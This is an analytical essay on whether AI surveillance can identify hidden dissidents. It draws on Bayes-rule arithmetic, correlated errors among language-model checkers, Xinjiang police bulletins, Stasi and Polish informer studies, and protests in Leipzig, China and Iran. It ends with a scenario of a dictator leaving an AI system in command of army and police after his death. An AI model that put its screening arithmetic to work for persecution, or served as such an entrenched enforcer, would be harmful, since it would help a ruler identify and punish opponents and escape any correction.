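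Officers can sometimes find a person without knowing their name by following them home on camera. *The global net* (Anna, 2026), a newsletter, summarises a France 24 report on how French police investigated looting in October 2026. Police looked for videos of the looting on TikTok and other sites, worked out where they had been filmed, and then used street cameras to trace the looters' movements, in some cases to their home addresses. If officers started from the apartment block in the same way, they might be able to follow the woman from camera to camera by her coat, even if no camera got a clear view of her face. They could lose her in any gap between cameras, or start following someone else in a similar coat.

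Without an event to start from, police can only search for types of behaviour, as in Xinjiang.

### Where cameras are still scarce

Analysts cited by Kang and Mednick estimate that the world has more than a billion security cameras, three times as many as a decade ago. No police force can access most of them, because they belong to shops, landlords and householders, and many store footage only on site. In March 2026, only 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales used live face recognition, according to POST, although the government had announced 40 new camera vans to extend it to the rest.

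Connecting existing cameras is probably the cheapest way to extend coverage. Anna reports that police in Hong Kong plan to link cameras in shopping centres to their network, and that some will provide live pictures around the clock. The government also wants 60,000 cameras in its own network within two years. Fixed cameras on a pair of streets or at a station entrance may be enough to see most of a district's commuters. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports that police cameras in the London borough of Croydon scanned 470,000 faces during a trial.

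Surveillance costs far more per person watched in the countryside. The United States plans to spend $1 billion on 1,500 surveillance towers, mainly for its border with Mexico, or about $670,000 each. Their cameras can capture a detailed image from up to two miles away, so one tower could cover about 12.5 square miles of flat, open ground. Covering the contiguous United States, roughly three million square miles, would take about 240,000 towers and $160 billion, before running costs. Hills, woods, buildings and the overlap needed to avoid gaps would all increase the number of towers.

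Such towers would also provide less information than a city camera does. Their software can tell a person from an animal or a vehicle and track that person from one tower's range into the next, but identifying someone crossing a field at night would take a better image or an officer sent to ask who they are.

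## Whether false alarms still protect people who hide

When police have no incident, face or name to start from, they have to screen everybody, and most of the people they flag will be innocent. Anastasopoulos and Lian give the example of a system that is 99 per cent accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It catches most of the ten but also flags thousands of innocent people. "No amount of processing power can change this arithmetic of rare events," they write. The arithmetic is right for a single test, but it doesn't account for software that also checks the alerts.

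### One test on a million people

Suppose the ten are organisers of an underground network, and the system correctly classifies 99 per cent of organisers and 99 per cent of everyone else. On average it flags 9.9 organisers and about 10,000 innocent people. Recall is 99 per cent, but precision is about 0.1 per cent, or one organiser for every thousand people flagged.

This is an example of Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century English clergyman Thomas Bayes. In words, the chance that a flagged person is an organiser equals the share of the population who are flagged organisers, divided by the share who are flagged at all. In symbols, with *O* for organiser, *N* for everyone else, *F* for flagged, and a vertical line meaning "given":

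*P*(*O* | *F*) = *P*(*F* | *O*)*P*(*O*) ÷ (*P*(*F* | *O*)*P*(*O*) + *P*(*F* | *N*)*P*(*N*))

Here that is (0.99 × 0.00001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.99999), or about 0.001.

The rule is easier to use with odds. Before the test, the odds that a person is an organiser are 1 to 99,999. The test is 99 times as likely to flag an organiser as anyone else (99 per cent against 1 per cent), so a flag multiplies the odds by 99, to about 1 to 1,010.

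A service can therefore improve its results by starting with better odds. If it knows that one of 60 visitors to an apartment block left a leaflet, the odds for each visitor start at 1 to 59. If the same test then flagged a visitor, the odds would rise to 99 to 59, a 63 per cent chance that this visitor left the leaflet.

### Letting software check the alerts

The other way to improve the results is to test the flagged people again. Lermen and colleagues paid $1 to $4 for an AI agent to investigate each online profile. Checking someone's phone and camera records is a different job, but if it cost the same, a second check on everyone flagged would cost $10,000 to $40,000. If that check is also right 99 per cent of the time, and its mistakes are independent of the first test's, it would leave about 100 innocent people on the list. A third check, on the roughly 110 people left, would cost a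 few hundred dollars at most.

| Checks passed | Organisers still flagged | Innocent people still flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9.9 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Two | 9.8 | 100 | 9% |
| Three | 9.7 | 1 | 91% |

The Stasi had 18 operational officers for the 90,000 people of Perleberg, or 200 per million. If an officer needed a day to check each alert, 10,000 alerts would keep 200 officers busy for ten weeks, while 100 alerts would take them half a day. The service could also keep a list of people it had cleared, so that the next scan did not flag them again for the same reason.

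On these assumptions, better AI avoids the flood of false alarms. The rarity of organisers guarantees that flood only while the error rate stays at 1 per cent. If three independent checks each have that error rate, all three will wrongly flag the same innocent person only one time in a million.

However, each repeated check can also clear a real organiser. If each check recognised only 80 per cent of organisers, three independent checks would clear about five of the ten.

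### When the checks make the same mistakes

The table depends on the checks making unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely when they use the same records. Any model based only on phone movements may classify a piano teacher who visits a different flat every evening as a courier.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers both accept the same false claim:

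*p*₁*p*₂ + *c*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the checkers' error rates, and *c* is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. With error rates of 1 per cent and a correlation of 0.3, the two checks would leave about 3,070 false alarms per million people, compared with 100 if the errors were unrelated.

The same result would occur if 3,000 of the 10,000 innocent people had something in their records that made every check flag them, and the second check cleared 99 per cent of the other 7,000. A third check would then clear nearly all of the remaining 70 and none of the 3,000. The service would be left with a list of about 3,000 people, about ten of them organisers, and more checks of the same kind would not shorten it.

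Correlations of about this size are common between language models. Gorbett and colleagues found an average of 0.25 when pairs of models judged factual claims. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found 0.39 among nine models from seven families that judged how pairs of sentences were related. The nine models were equivalent to about two independent judges. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9 per cent of the time, whereas nine independent judges would almost never have been unanimous and wrong.

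More capable models may not solve this. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. They also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, a task closer to screening people, and the more accurate models again made more similar errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. But none of these tests used surveillance records, so they don't show how strongly errors about real suspects would correlate.

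A service could find some shared mistakes by asking opposite questions. If a model agrees that a woman is a courier and, when asked separately, agrees that she is not, one of its answers must be wrong. Gorbett and colleagues use such contradictions to measure shared error without knowing the right answers. They could detect between 30 and 78 per cent of the false claims that two models had both accepted. The rest were consistent mistakes, which this method cannot distinguish from correct answers.

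A different kind of record would help more. A record of payments from pupils' parents would clear the piano teacher at once, however suspicious her evenings looked. So the gain from automated review depends heavily on how many independent kinds of record the service holds.

In Xinjiang, one false alarm could often lead to another. A leaked bulletin from the regional Communist Party committee, *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 20* (2017), describes a search that began with 1,869,310 Uyghur users of a file-sharing app, Kuai Ya. The platform narrowed them down to 40,557 by picking out those who belonged to groups the authorities already distrusted. By far the largest group was 26,602 people listed as criminal detainees. If the police had detained any of them by mistake, this search would have flagged them again.

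### People who leave nothing to check

Checking more often doesn't help identify an organiser who has left no usable trace. The system can't distinguish that organiser from anybody else, so it flags both equally often. The odds that a flagged person is the organiser therefore stay at 1 to 99,999, however many checks are run.

If four of the ten organisers pass messages by hand, keep ordinary routines and have no recorded contact with the other six, the service can expect to find at most six of them, however many checks it runs. The other four will be among the roughly 990,000 people whom the first test did not flag, and nobody will review their files.

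As with silent phones, this protection disappears if leaving no trace is itself unusual. The Kuai Ya bulletin also counted 1,597 "disconnected" targets who had "shut down more than three times", probably meaning their phones.

### How fast each side can change

A test also becomes less accurate as people learn what it looks for. Suppose a new signal identifies nine of the ten organisers, and each month half of those it still identifies learn of it and change their habits. It would identify four or five after one month and fewer than one after four months. A service that found an equally good new signal every six months would identify about three organisers in an average month, or about seven if it found one every two months.

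Organisers may be slow to find out what gave them away, because they usually have to work it out from arrests or leaks, and the police can hide the reason for an arrest. Avoiding a signal also means giving up something useful, such as a quick way to send messages or a place to meet recruits. Changing a habit doesn't remove the stored records of it.

The service's main difficulty is that ten organisers in a million people give a model very little to learn from, and those the police have already caught may have been the careless ones. In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, an interview with Molly Roberts and Jennifer Pan, two scholars of Chinese censorship, Truex suggests that China may have too few active dissidents to train such systems well.

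Engineers used to need new examples to retrain a model, but an officer can now describe a new signal to a language model in a sentence. That shortens the delay, though somebody still has to discover the signal. Roberts calls the contest a cat-and-mouse game and expects neither side to win outright. Pan adds that AI produces a lot of new text, so governments may have more to sort through. She does not know whether their work will become easier overall.

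### The red codes in Henan

Even a well-trained model can go wrong if people give it false information. Ordinary citizens do this when they hide their opinions, and this weakened the censorship software in Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. According to Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023), Yang used ten million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and a real company's model that scored the posts for political sensitivity.

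Officials can also falsify data, as they did in Henan province in 2022. Four small banks there froze withdrawals in April, and depositors travelled to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to demand their money. In June, many of them found that their Covid health codes had turned red, a status meant for infected people and their close contacts.

Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga* reports the official investigation's finding that Feng Xianbin, who ran a department in the city's epidemic-control office, and his deputy, Zhang Linlin, decided on the red codes without authorisation and ordered three other people to carry out the decision. They gave red codes to 1,317 depositors, 446 of whom were already in Zhengzhou. Patricia Thornton, who studies Chinese politics, describes people who arrived by train and couldn't leave the station because their codes changed when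 they scanned in at the exit. One depositor said the codes of four relatives registered in her household had also turned red.

The red codes were false alarms about infection, but they were probably quite accurate in picking out people who might protest, because the officials had obtained the banks' customer details. The investigators did not explain how. A few officials had repurposed a system built to track infection, without using an algorithm to predict who would protest. Anyone in Beijing who relied on the health data would have seen a cluster of risky contacts that did not exist.

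Turning depositors' health codes red worked only for a while. The codes turned green after the press reported the story, and the city punished five people. But Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022) reports that codes turned red again three weeks later, and that many went back to green as soon as their owners called a city hotline. Thornton writes that the codes kept many people away from a protest. Others reached it, and local police and men in white shirts beat many of them.

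Roberts argues that machines could reduce the government's dependence on officials who have interests of their own. This seems right for cameras and phone logs, which no official fills in. It is less true of a health code or a suspect's file, which a local official can change.

### How much error a ruler will accept

Anastasopoulos and Lian assume that punishing innocent people seriously harms a ruler's interests. Some rulers have considered that harm acceptable. After the platform in Xinjiang flagged 24,412 people in one week, officials had to verify each case. According to the Xinjiang Party Committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017), they interned or detained 16,389 people, put 2,096 under surveillance and listed 5,508 as people they could not detain for the time being. That leaves about 400 people, fewer than 2 per cent, whom they might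 have cleared. This remainder is approximate because some regional figures in the English translation don't add up. The Chinese government has called the leaked documents "pure fabrication", according to ICIJ, the journalists' network that published them.

It is very unlikely that 98 per cent of the people flagged were dangerous. The same bulletin reports problems with phones registered under false names, borrowed identity papers, and dead people's documents that others were still using. The committee called such people "risks within risks". Under the Kuai Ya bulletin, officials had to send people they could not yet clear of suspicion to "concentrated training" and report back within three days. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2018) reports that the authorities held people in such centres indefinitely, without charge or trial. Officials reviewed the alerts, but a case they could not resolve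 counted against the suspect.

Stalin's secret police, the NKVD, sometimes had quotas to fill before they had identified suspects. *Dictators, Repression and the Median Citizen* (Gregory, Schröder and Sonin, 2006) describes an order of July 1937 that gave each region quotas for executions and imprisonments, totalling 268,950 people. Regional officials could ask for higher limits, and many did. By November 1938 they had sentenced 767,397 people under the order, about half of them to death. When officials have to fill a quota, they lower the standard of suspicion until they have enough names.

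Gregory and colleagues argue that such killing can be rational for a ruler with poor information. In their model, a share *a* of the population are enemies, and a revolt succeeds if that share stays above a limit *t*. The police label each person correctly with probability *q*. By Bayes' rule, the share of real enemies among people labelled as enemies is

*s* = *qa* ÷ (*qa* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *a*))

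and the ruler has to remove a share (*a* − *t*) ÷ (*s* − *t*) of the population to be safe. Suppose that 10 per cent of a million people are enemies and the ruler can tolerate 8 per cent.

| Labels that are correct | People removed | Of those, innocent |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 158,900 | 126,200 |
| 90% | 47,600 | 23,800 |
| 99% | 23,900 | 2,000 |

Better information would spare most of the innocent people in this example. But in the model, repression also becomes more attractive relative to holding free elections as the police get better at identifying enemies. AI might therefore make purges both more precise and more common.

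The model leaves out the backlash that Anastasopoulos and Lian emphasise, because it treats the number of enemies as fixed, although a wrongful arrest may create new ones. It also assumes that removing enemies prevents a revolt, which the East German evidence on arrests can help to test. In the example with ten organisers, a ruler who arrested everyone flagged by the first test would gain nothing if one wrongful arrest in a thousand created a new organiser. After three independent checks, the single remaining wrongful arrest would have to create about ten new organisers to have the same effect. Cheap review would let a ruler avoid most of the backlash as well as most of the work.

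Officials can tolerate many more false alarms when the punishment is mild. A red health code, unlike a prison sentence, takes almost no effort to impose and can be reversed the same day.

### The protection that remains

False alarms protect organisers only while the security service can't sort the list of people flagged and the ruler won't punish everyone on it. In the original example, about 10,000 people are flagged at the start, including nine or ten organisers. Services used to lack the staff to sort such lists, but AI review removes that limit. It still can't tell an organiser from an innocent person whose records look the same, so some organisers will stay hidden.

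False alarms do not protect people who hide if the authorities are willing to intern everyone the software flags, as those in Xinjiang largely were. An organiser there would have had to avoid being flagged at all, by leaving no trace the software could use and no gap in the data that it could detect.

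## Whether identifying opponents is enough to stop them

A ruler with an accurate list of opponents still has to act on it, and acting may create new opponents. By June 1989 the Stasi had counted about 2,500 active members of opposition groups, but the Berlin Wall opened five months later. Statistical studies of East Germany and Poland compare many places, so they give some idea of how closer surveillance affected people before the largest crowds gathered.

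### More informers, fewer prisoners

In *The Impact of Domestic Surveillance on Political Imprisonment*, Steinert (2023) used data from 1983 to 1988 to test whether East Germans were more likely to go to prison for political reasons in counties with more Stasi informers. He counted people in the Stasi's prisoner database who had been convicted under the political parts of the criminal code, and assigned them to the counties where they had lived.

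He compared these figures with the previous year's number of informers, both per resident and per person under an "operative identity check". Officers opened such a check on people they suspected but had not yet classed as opponents. A county with 300 informers and 100 open checks had three informers per suspect.

Counties with more informers per suspect had fewer political imprisonments. A high level of informers, compared with a low level, was associated with about five fewer imprisonments. Counties with more informers per resident also had fewer imprisonments, but more cases of *Zersetzung*, the Stasi's covert harassment.

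The first of Steinert's two reasons is that better information clears innocent people. Suppose officers suspect 100 people, 20 of whom are real opponents. A service determined to miss no one will jail all 100 if it can't tell them apart, and only 20 if it can. A service that jails only people it is sure about might jail five at first, and all 20 opponents once it has better information. Better information can therefore mean fewer prisoners under one ruler and more under another. This may be why research on other autocracies has found that surveillance and violent repression rise together.

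The second reason is that a service with many informers has less need to make an example of anyone. People already assume it will catch them, and its informers are close enough to its targets to harass them secretly.

The finding on imprisonment held up in nearly all of Steinert's checks, but it comes from comparing different counties rather than the same county over time, because the number of informers in each county barely changed over the period. The Stasi also put more informers where it expected trouble. Steinert adjusts for this using the number of confirmed opponents on file and the strength of West German television signals, which influenced where the Stasi placed informers, though television may also have influenced viewers directly.

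His measure, informers per suspect, has another weakness. A quiet county has few suspects, so it has a high ratio of informers to suspects and few prisoners even if the informers did nothing useful. Adjusting for confirmed opponents reduces this problem but may not remove it. The finding on *Zersetzung* is less secure, because it held up only for informers per resident and lost statistical significance in some checks.

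Fewer prisoners does not necessarily mean less opposition, either. Steinert's records end before the 1989 protests, but they show exceptionally high political imprisonment in Leipzig in 1988. If jailing opponents reliably prevented revolt, as assumed in the model of Stalin's purges, Leipzig should have been quieter than most places the following year, but it became the centre of the protests. Leipzig alone is not conclusive evidence, since it may have had more prisoners because it already had more opponents.

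### Police officers, priests and strikes

Political scientists compared the number of secret police officers in each of 297 municipalities in Upper Silesia, an industrial region of southern Poland, with 276 strikes linked to Solidarity between 1980 and 1986. Each additional officer was associated with 0.09 standard deviations more protest. A standard deviation is a typical distance from the average, so this is a small difference for one officer, but ten more officers would be associated with almost a full standard deviation more protest if the relationship were linear. When the researchers compared each municipality with itself over time, the estimate rose to 0.16.

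Individual resistance, by contrast, was lower where there were more officers. The government expected people to do unpaid work on some Saturdays, and many signed the attendance list and then did very little. The researchers treated a low value of work per resident as a sign of sabotage. Each additional officer was associated with 0.07 standard deviations less sabotage.

The obvious objection is that the police sent officers where they expected strikes. The researchers therefore looked for a factor that increased surveillance in some towns but was unrelated to how rebellious they were. They chose the presence of Catholic priests who had become informers in the early years of communist rule.

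The secret police searched for compromising information about priests and put pressure on those who drank or had fallen out with their bishops. But the Church decided where priests served, usually to fill a vacancy, and most were in their parishes before the police began recruiting them. It was therefore largely a matter of chance whether a town had a priest who would give in. A priest who did could help the police find more informers, partly by using what parishioners told him in confession. In one area the network grew from 2 informers to 14 in two months of 1952.

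The researchers found that towns with a priest who informed had more strikes later. They also found that neither resistance before 1949 nor the number of officers at that time predicted which towns would have such a priest. This makes surveillance a more likely cause of the strikes than an earlier habit of rebellion.

The method still assumes that the priests affected strikes in the 1980s only through surveillance. This is a strong assumption over thirty years, because a parish that learned its priest had been an informer might have turned against the government for that reason alone.

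The researchers attribute the extra strikes partly to anger, the emotion most closely linked to surveillance in 62 testimonies by dissidents. Suspicion also gave people a reason to oppose the government openly. When Kazimierz Świtoń joined a Catholic group in Katowice in 1977, its members suspected him of being an agent and asked him to prove himself by joining a public hunger strike, which he did.

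The researchers attribute the drop in sabotage to organisers keeping members disciplined so that the authorities had no excuse to use force. This doesn't fit the dates very well, because the sabotage figures are from 1975 to 1979 and Solidarity was founded in 1980. Earlier opposition groups would have had to impose that discipline. The researchers also couldn't follow sabotage within each municipality over time, so the sabotage result is weaker than the one on strikes.

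### Distrust that outlasted the Stasi

Each Stasi district office decided how heavily to use informers, so neighbouring counties on either side of a district border could have different numbers of them for reasons unrelated to local conditions. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) compared such counties, using surveys that had followed the same East Germans since June 1990.

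In the average county, 38 of every 10,000 residents were informers who spied on others. People from counties with 14 more of these informers per 10,000 residents (one standard deviation) trusted strangers less in 2003 and 2008, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. That is equivalent to moving from the 50th percentile of trust to roughly the 46th. They were also 4.5 percentage points less likely to intend to vote and earned about €84 a month less.

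However, the share of informers differed little between neighbouring counties. The average difference was 0.15 percentage points across a district border and 0.12 points within a district, so the method relies on only slightly more variation than existed between neighbours in the same district. Something else could also have changed at the borders, although Lichter and colleagues found no sign of this in data on religion, voting and unemployment from the 1920s and 1930s.

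These results can all be true because they measure different reactions. A town with many informers might have few political trials because officers preferred anonymous letters, and its people might still distrust strangers fifteen years after the informers had gone. In Poland, Solidarity gave people who distrusted each other a way to strike together, and someone who took a public risk for the union was easier to trust. East Germany had no comparable organisation.

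Another difference is that the Polish secret police were often clumsy and people noticed them, whereas many East Germans learned who had spied on them only when the files were opened. The researchers who studied Upper Silesia suspect that digital surveillance causes less anger because people can't see it, though they admit this is speculation. If they are right, a service that replaced officers at the factory gate with software might face fewer strikes even if it gathered no more information.

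### Leipzig, 9 October 1989

The police tried to stop Leipzig's Monday demonstrations while they were still small. On 11 September 1989 they surrounded people leaving the prayers at St Nicholas' Church and arrested dozens, and courts sent some to prison. Supporters put flowers and candles at the church windows, and the marches grew to about 20,000 people on 2 October and about 70,000 a week later.

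Many of those who came on 9 October expected shooting. East Germany's parliament had approved of the Chinese government's killing of protesters in Beijing that June, and a local newspaper had printed a letter in which a militia commander said he was ready to defend socialism with weapons. That evening, loudspeakers broadcast an appeal for calm and dialogue from six well-known residents, including the conductor Kurt Masur and three local party secretaries.

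Helmut Hackenberg, the district's acting party leader, asked Berlin for instructions. Egon Krenz, the Politburo member responsible for security, called back to approve restraint only after most of the march had passed. By then, Hackenberg had already decided not to use force.

More information about the marchers would hardly have helped Hackenberg. He could see that they outnumbered his 8,000 men almost nine to one, and he did not need their names to order an attack. But he had no clear order from Berlin and was not confident that an attack would end well.

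The Stasi had also planned to act before a crisis got that far. It kept lists of about 3,000 people to arrest and nearly 11,000 to intern in an emergency, but the leadership never ordered it to use them. Interning these people in August might have left the Monday prayers without their organisers. By October it would probably have been too late, because everybody in Leipzig knew where and when people gathered on Mondays, and the marchers did not need anyone to call them out. Tens of thousands of East Germans had also escaped to the West through Hungary that summer, and arresting dissidents would not have addressed the reasons they left.

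### China's White Paper protests

Chinese police had much better technology in November 2022 but far less warning. On 24 November a fire in a block of flats in Ürümqi killed at least ten people, and many Chinese blamed Covid barriers for slowing residents' escape. Two days later a vigil in Shanghai became a protest, and by the next evening protests had spread to Beijing and other cities. Protesters held up blank sheets of paper. Many did not know one another, so the police had no organisation to infiltrate beforehand.

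By 28 November, police had filled the streets where people had gathered, and they stopped passers-by to check their phones for foreign apps. They also called people whose phones had been nearby, including Zhang in Beijing. The big protests did not resume. Tracing people may have helped prevent a second round, but so may the officers in the streets, and both started at about the same time.

Anastasopoulos and Lian report that the authorities detained or pressured some participants and suppressed public discussion of the protests, even as the government eased its Covid rules in December. Cao Zhixin, a young editor at a publishing house, had attended the vigil in Beijing. The police questioned her shortly afterwards and released her, then detained her in late December and held her until April.

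By then the protesters had got much of what they wanted, although the economy and the spread of the virus had also pushed the government to change course. Punishing Cao could not reverse that, but it could make people more reluctant to attend the next vigil. Suppressing discussion also made it harder for others to learn that protest might have worked.

### Iran in January 2026

Iran's protests began on 28 December 2025, after the currency collapsed. UN News' *Fact-finding mission urges Iran to end protest violence and restore internet* (2026) reported protests in at least 46 cities as they entered their third week. The president at first spoke of listening to the protesters, but on 3 January the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, said that "rioters" must "be put in their place".

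On the evening of 8 January, as millions of people took to the streets, the government cut off the internet, mobile phones and landlines. The next day the National Security Council reportedly ordered the security forces to crack down "without any restraint", according to the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026). Witnesses told the mission they saw security forces fire rifles and heavy machine guns at crowds. More than 200 injured people reportedly arrived at one Tehran hospital within an hour.

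Troops can fire into a crowd without knowing who is in it. When the government shut down the phone networks, it probably also gave up much of the data it would have used to identify people. It apparently cared more about stopping protesters from communicating and about hiding the killing.

The number of deaths is still uncertain. The government published its first total on 21 January. Iran Human Rights' *Iran Protests Death Toll* (2026) gave a higher count the next day, based on reports from sources the group considers reliable, and said the real number was higher still. UN Geneva (2026) reported much larger estimates from civil society groups but said the shutdown made it impossible to verify any of the figures.

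| Source | Date | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian government | 21 January | 3,117, including security forces |
| Iran Human Rights | 22 January | At least 3,428 |
| A rights group cited by the UN Human Rights Council | March | Over 7,000, including up to 6,500 protesters |
| Civil society estimates cited by UN Geneva | January | Up to tens of thousands |
| Anastasopoulos and Lian | April | May have exceeded 30,000 |

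The government's figure is almost certainly too low. According to Iran International's *UN probe says Iran protest deaths likely far higher than official figures* (2026), the UN mission had credible information that the number of protesters killed was "much higher". The government classed only 690 of the dead as "rioters", but that breakdown is also unreliable, because witnesses told the mission that officials made families say terrorists had killed their relatives or that the dead had belonged to a pro-government militia.

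There is good evidence that security forces killed more than 7,000 people. They may have killed more than 30,000, but none of these sources documents that many. In September the UN fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that the killings had taken place "on a massive scale in all provinces", according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). Iran has never let the mission into the country, and witnesses fear reprisals against their families.

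Identifying people became more important after the shooting. By mid-February the authorities had arrested more than 50,000 people, by one rights group's estimate, and the judiciary said it had referred 10,538 for prosecution. If only two million people had taken part, that would be one arrest for every 40 participants. CHRI's *UN Fact-Finding Mission Urgently Calls on Iran to Immediately Halt Executions* (2026) reports that ten young men were facing execution in July over protests in Isfahan on 8 January.

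It is hard to tell how well these punishments deterred further protest, because the United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February, and air raids also keep people off the streets.

### Acting before a crowd forms

In all three countries, most protesters had done nothing beforehand that would have put them on a list of organisers. Early arrests work best when a protest depends on particular people. Suppose any of ten people could start a protest, and each has an even chance of trying. The chance that at least one will try is 99.9 per cent, and it is still 75 per cent if the police detain eight of them. But if a march needs at least six of the ten to arrange buses, stewards and loudspeakers, detaining five is enough to stop it.

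The time a government has to respond also matters. In Leipzig, five weeks passed between the first Monday demonstration of September and the march of 70,000. Iran's government had 11 days between the first protests and the night of 8 January, and China's had about two days between the fire and the vigil in Shanghai.

With AI-scale surveillance, the Stasi could have identified the people who came back each week in Leipzig and visited them at home before the next Monday. Delhi's police did something similar in October 2026, when they phoned organisers and took them off trains. In Leipzig, such visits might have kept the crowd of 2 October smaller, which would have made the following Monday look more dangerous to everyone else. They might also have brought out more people, as the arrests of 11 September seem to have done. Honecker would have had to approve thousands of these visits just before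 the state's fortieth anniversary on 7 October, with foreign guests and reporters in the country.

In China, better prediction would probably have made little difference to the first vigil. Software could have flagged the online anger after the fire, but that anger was widespread, and the people who went to the vigil had mostly decided to go within hours. The police could have closed the street in Shanghai that night without identifying anybody. In Henan, they knew which bank depositors to expect, and acting early kept many people away.

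Iran had more time, and its security forces already knew many activists from earlier protests. Detaining them in the last days of December might have weakened some local protests, but it probably would not have kept millions of people at home, because the collapse of the currency had hurt nearly everyone and the protests had spread within days. Software might also have helped the government by estimating in December how many people were likely to come out. The government could then have made concessions or started shooting sooner.

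These are guesses about single events, and comparing many events would be a better test. Chinese cities, for example, got their camera and phone systems at different times. If such systems stop protests early, planned protests such as marches and strikes should become rarer once a city has one, while protests that follow a sudden shock, such as a fatal fire, should change much less. If both kinds declined equally, fear would be a more likely explanation than early arrests. Counting arrests would not settle the question, because Steinert's results show that arrests can fall while surveillance increases.

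Researchers would also need to know about gatherings that never took place. For each one, they would have to find out what the police knew and how many days in advance, and whether the same people met somewhere else a month later. Only the police are likely to have recorded most of this. Historians can read the Stasi's records because East Germany collapsed.

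## What this means for the concentration of power

East Germany's regime fell after huge open demonstrations, but most autocracies have ended in other ways. A ruler who can identify every leaflet writer may still lose a war, die in office or be overthrown by his own generals. How much AI raises the risk of lasting power concentration therefore depends on which of these endings it can prevent and how many of them required low-tech evasion.

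### How autocracies end

*Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) records when and how more than 1,900 regimes ended between 1789 and 2016. It counts a regime as over when the written or unwritten rules for choosing its leaders change substantially. Coups were the most common single cause, if coups by soldiers are grouped with those by palace or party insiders. But changes made by the rulers themselves, such as turning a monarchy into a republic or liberalising, together outnumbered coups.

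The data include democracies and colonies, so they don't show exactly how dictators fall. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 in coups, and uprisings removed 32. Another 30 gave way to public pressure for democracy, assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16.

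| Way of ending | How common since 1789 (Djuve and colleagues) | Does it depend on people conferring in secret? |
|---|---|---|
| Coup | Very common, but in steep decline since the 1970s | Yes, among a small number of officers or officials |
| Change guided by the rulers | Very common | Seldom, though reformers may hide their views for years beforehand |
| Defeat or intervention by another state | Common, especially around the world wars | Not among citizens |
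| Mass uprising | Less common, but rising in the years before 2016 | Partly: organisers may need secrecy early on, but crowds do not |
| Leader's natural death | Very rare as a cause by itself | No |
| Split in the elite | Not counted separately; may lead to a coup or a guided change | Yes, if the losers would face a purge |
| Refusal by soldiers and police | Not counted separately; often decides an uprising or coup | Sometimes, though soldiers can also refuse on the spot |

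Dictatorship often survives the removal of a dictator. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, covers 280 autocracies that existed between 1946 and 2010. Only about 45 per cent of leadership changes also ended the regime, and more than half of the regimes that broke down gave way to another autocracy. Fewer than a quarter of leadership changes therefore led to democracy. Democracy was less likely to follow when a regime fell to force or violence. Secrecy that protects colonels plotting against a dictator may therefore only produce a new one, although he would at least have seen that a dictator can be removed.

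Few regimes have broken down since 1995, but that may not last. Djuve and colleagues find that breakdowns come in waves. Between 1880 and the First World War, 1 to 5 per cent of regimes ended in any year, while about 20 per cent ended in 1848 and nearly as many in the years just after each world war. Regimes were also more likely to break down when incomes were low or the economy was shrinking. Better surveillance cannot fix economic problems such as Iran's currency crisis in December 2025.

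### The argument that totalitarian rule could last

The economist Bryan Caplan made the case for worrying about permanent dictatorship in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He calls a government totalitarian if it uses terror on a massive scale to try to remake how people think and behave.

Caplan argues that the main totalitarian regimes ended sooner than they had to. Nazi Germany faced no serious opposition at home and fell only to foreign armies. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their power was very secure even while millions starved. Their systems softened because their successors were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping in effect privatised Chinese farming, and Gorbachev's moderate reforms got out of control.

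The successors had lost faith partly because they could see that people in freer countries lived better. A regime can prevent such comparisons by isolating itself, as North Korea has, but then it falls behind its rivals and may become weak enough to conquer. Caplan concludes that a totalitarian world government would be much more stable than any earlier regime, because it would have no rivals to fear and no freer country to make its officials doubt.

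He expected better surveillance to make little difference. Soviet leaders after Stalin had kept the country afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The danger to the system came from "closet sceptics within the party", and he thought cameras would do little to expose them. He worried more about brain scans, genetic screening and drugs that could keep a dictator alive indefinitely.

If Caplan is right, software that reads every citizen's messages addresses a problem the Soviet leadership had already mostly solved. AI might do better than he expected at finding sceptics in the party, since it could compare an official's speeches with what he has written to friends over thirty years. But it could only find doubts that someone had expressed. In 1980, Gorbachev may not yet have held the views he acted on later in the decade, so even perfect records might not have kept him out of office.

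80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, describes in its overview of "stable totalitarianism" how AI might remove each of the threats that have brought down totalitarian states: war, resistance and failed successions. A state with a large lead in AI could conquer its rivals or frighten them into giving way. It could then watch for anyone, at home or abroad, gaining enough power to threaten it. The dictator could also leave an AI system in charge of the army and police, with instructions to pursue the same goals after his death. Digital error correction would keep those goals from drifting the way human successors' goals do.

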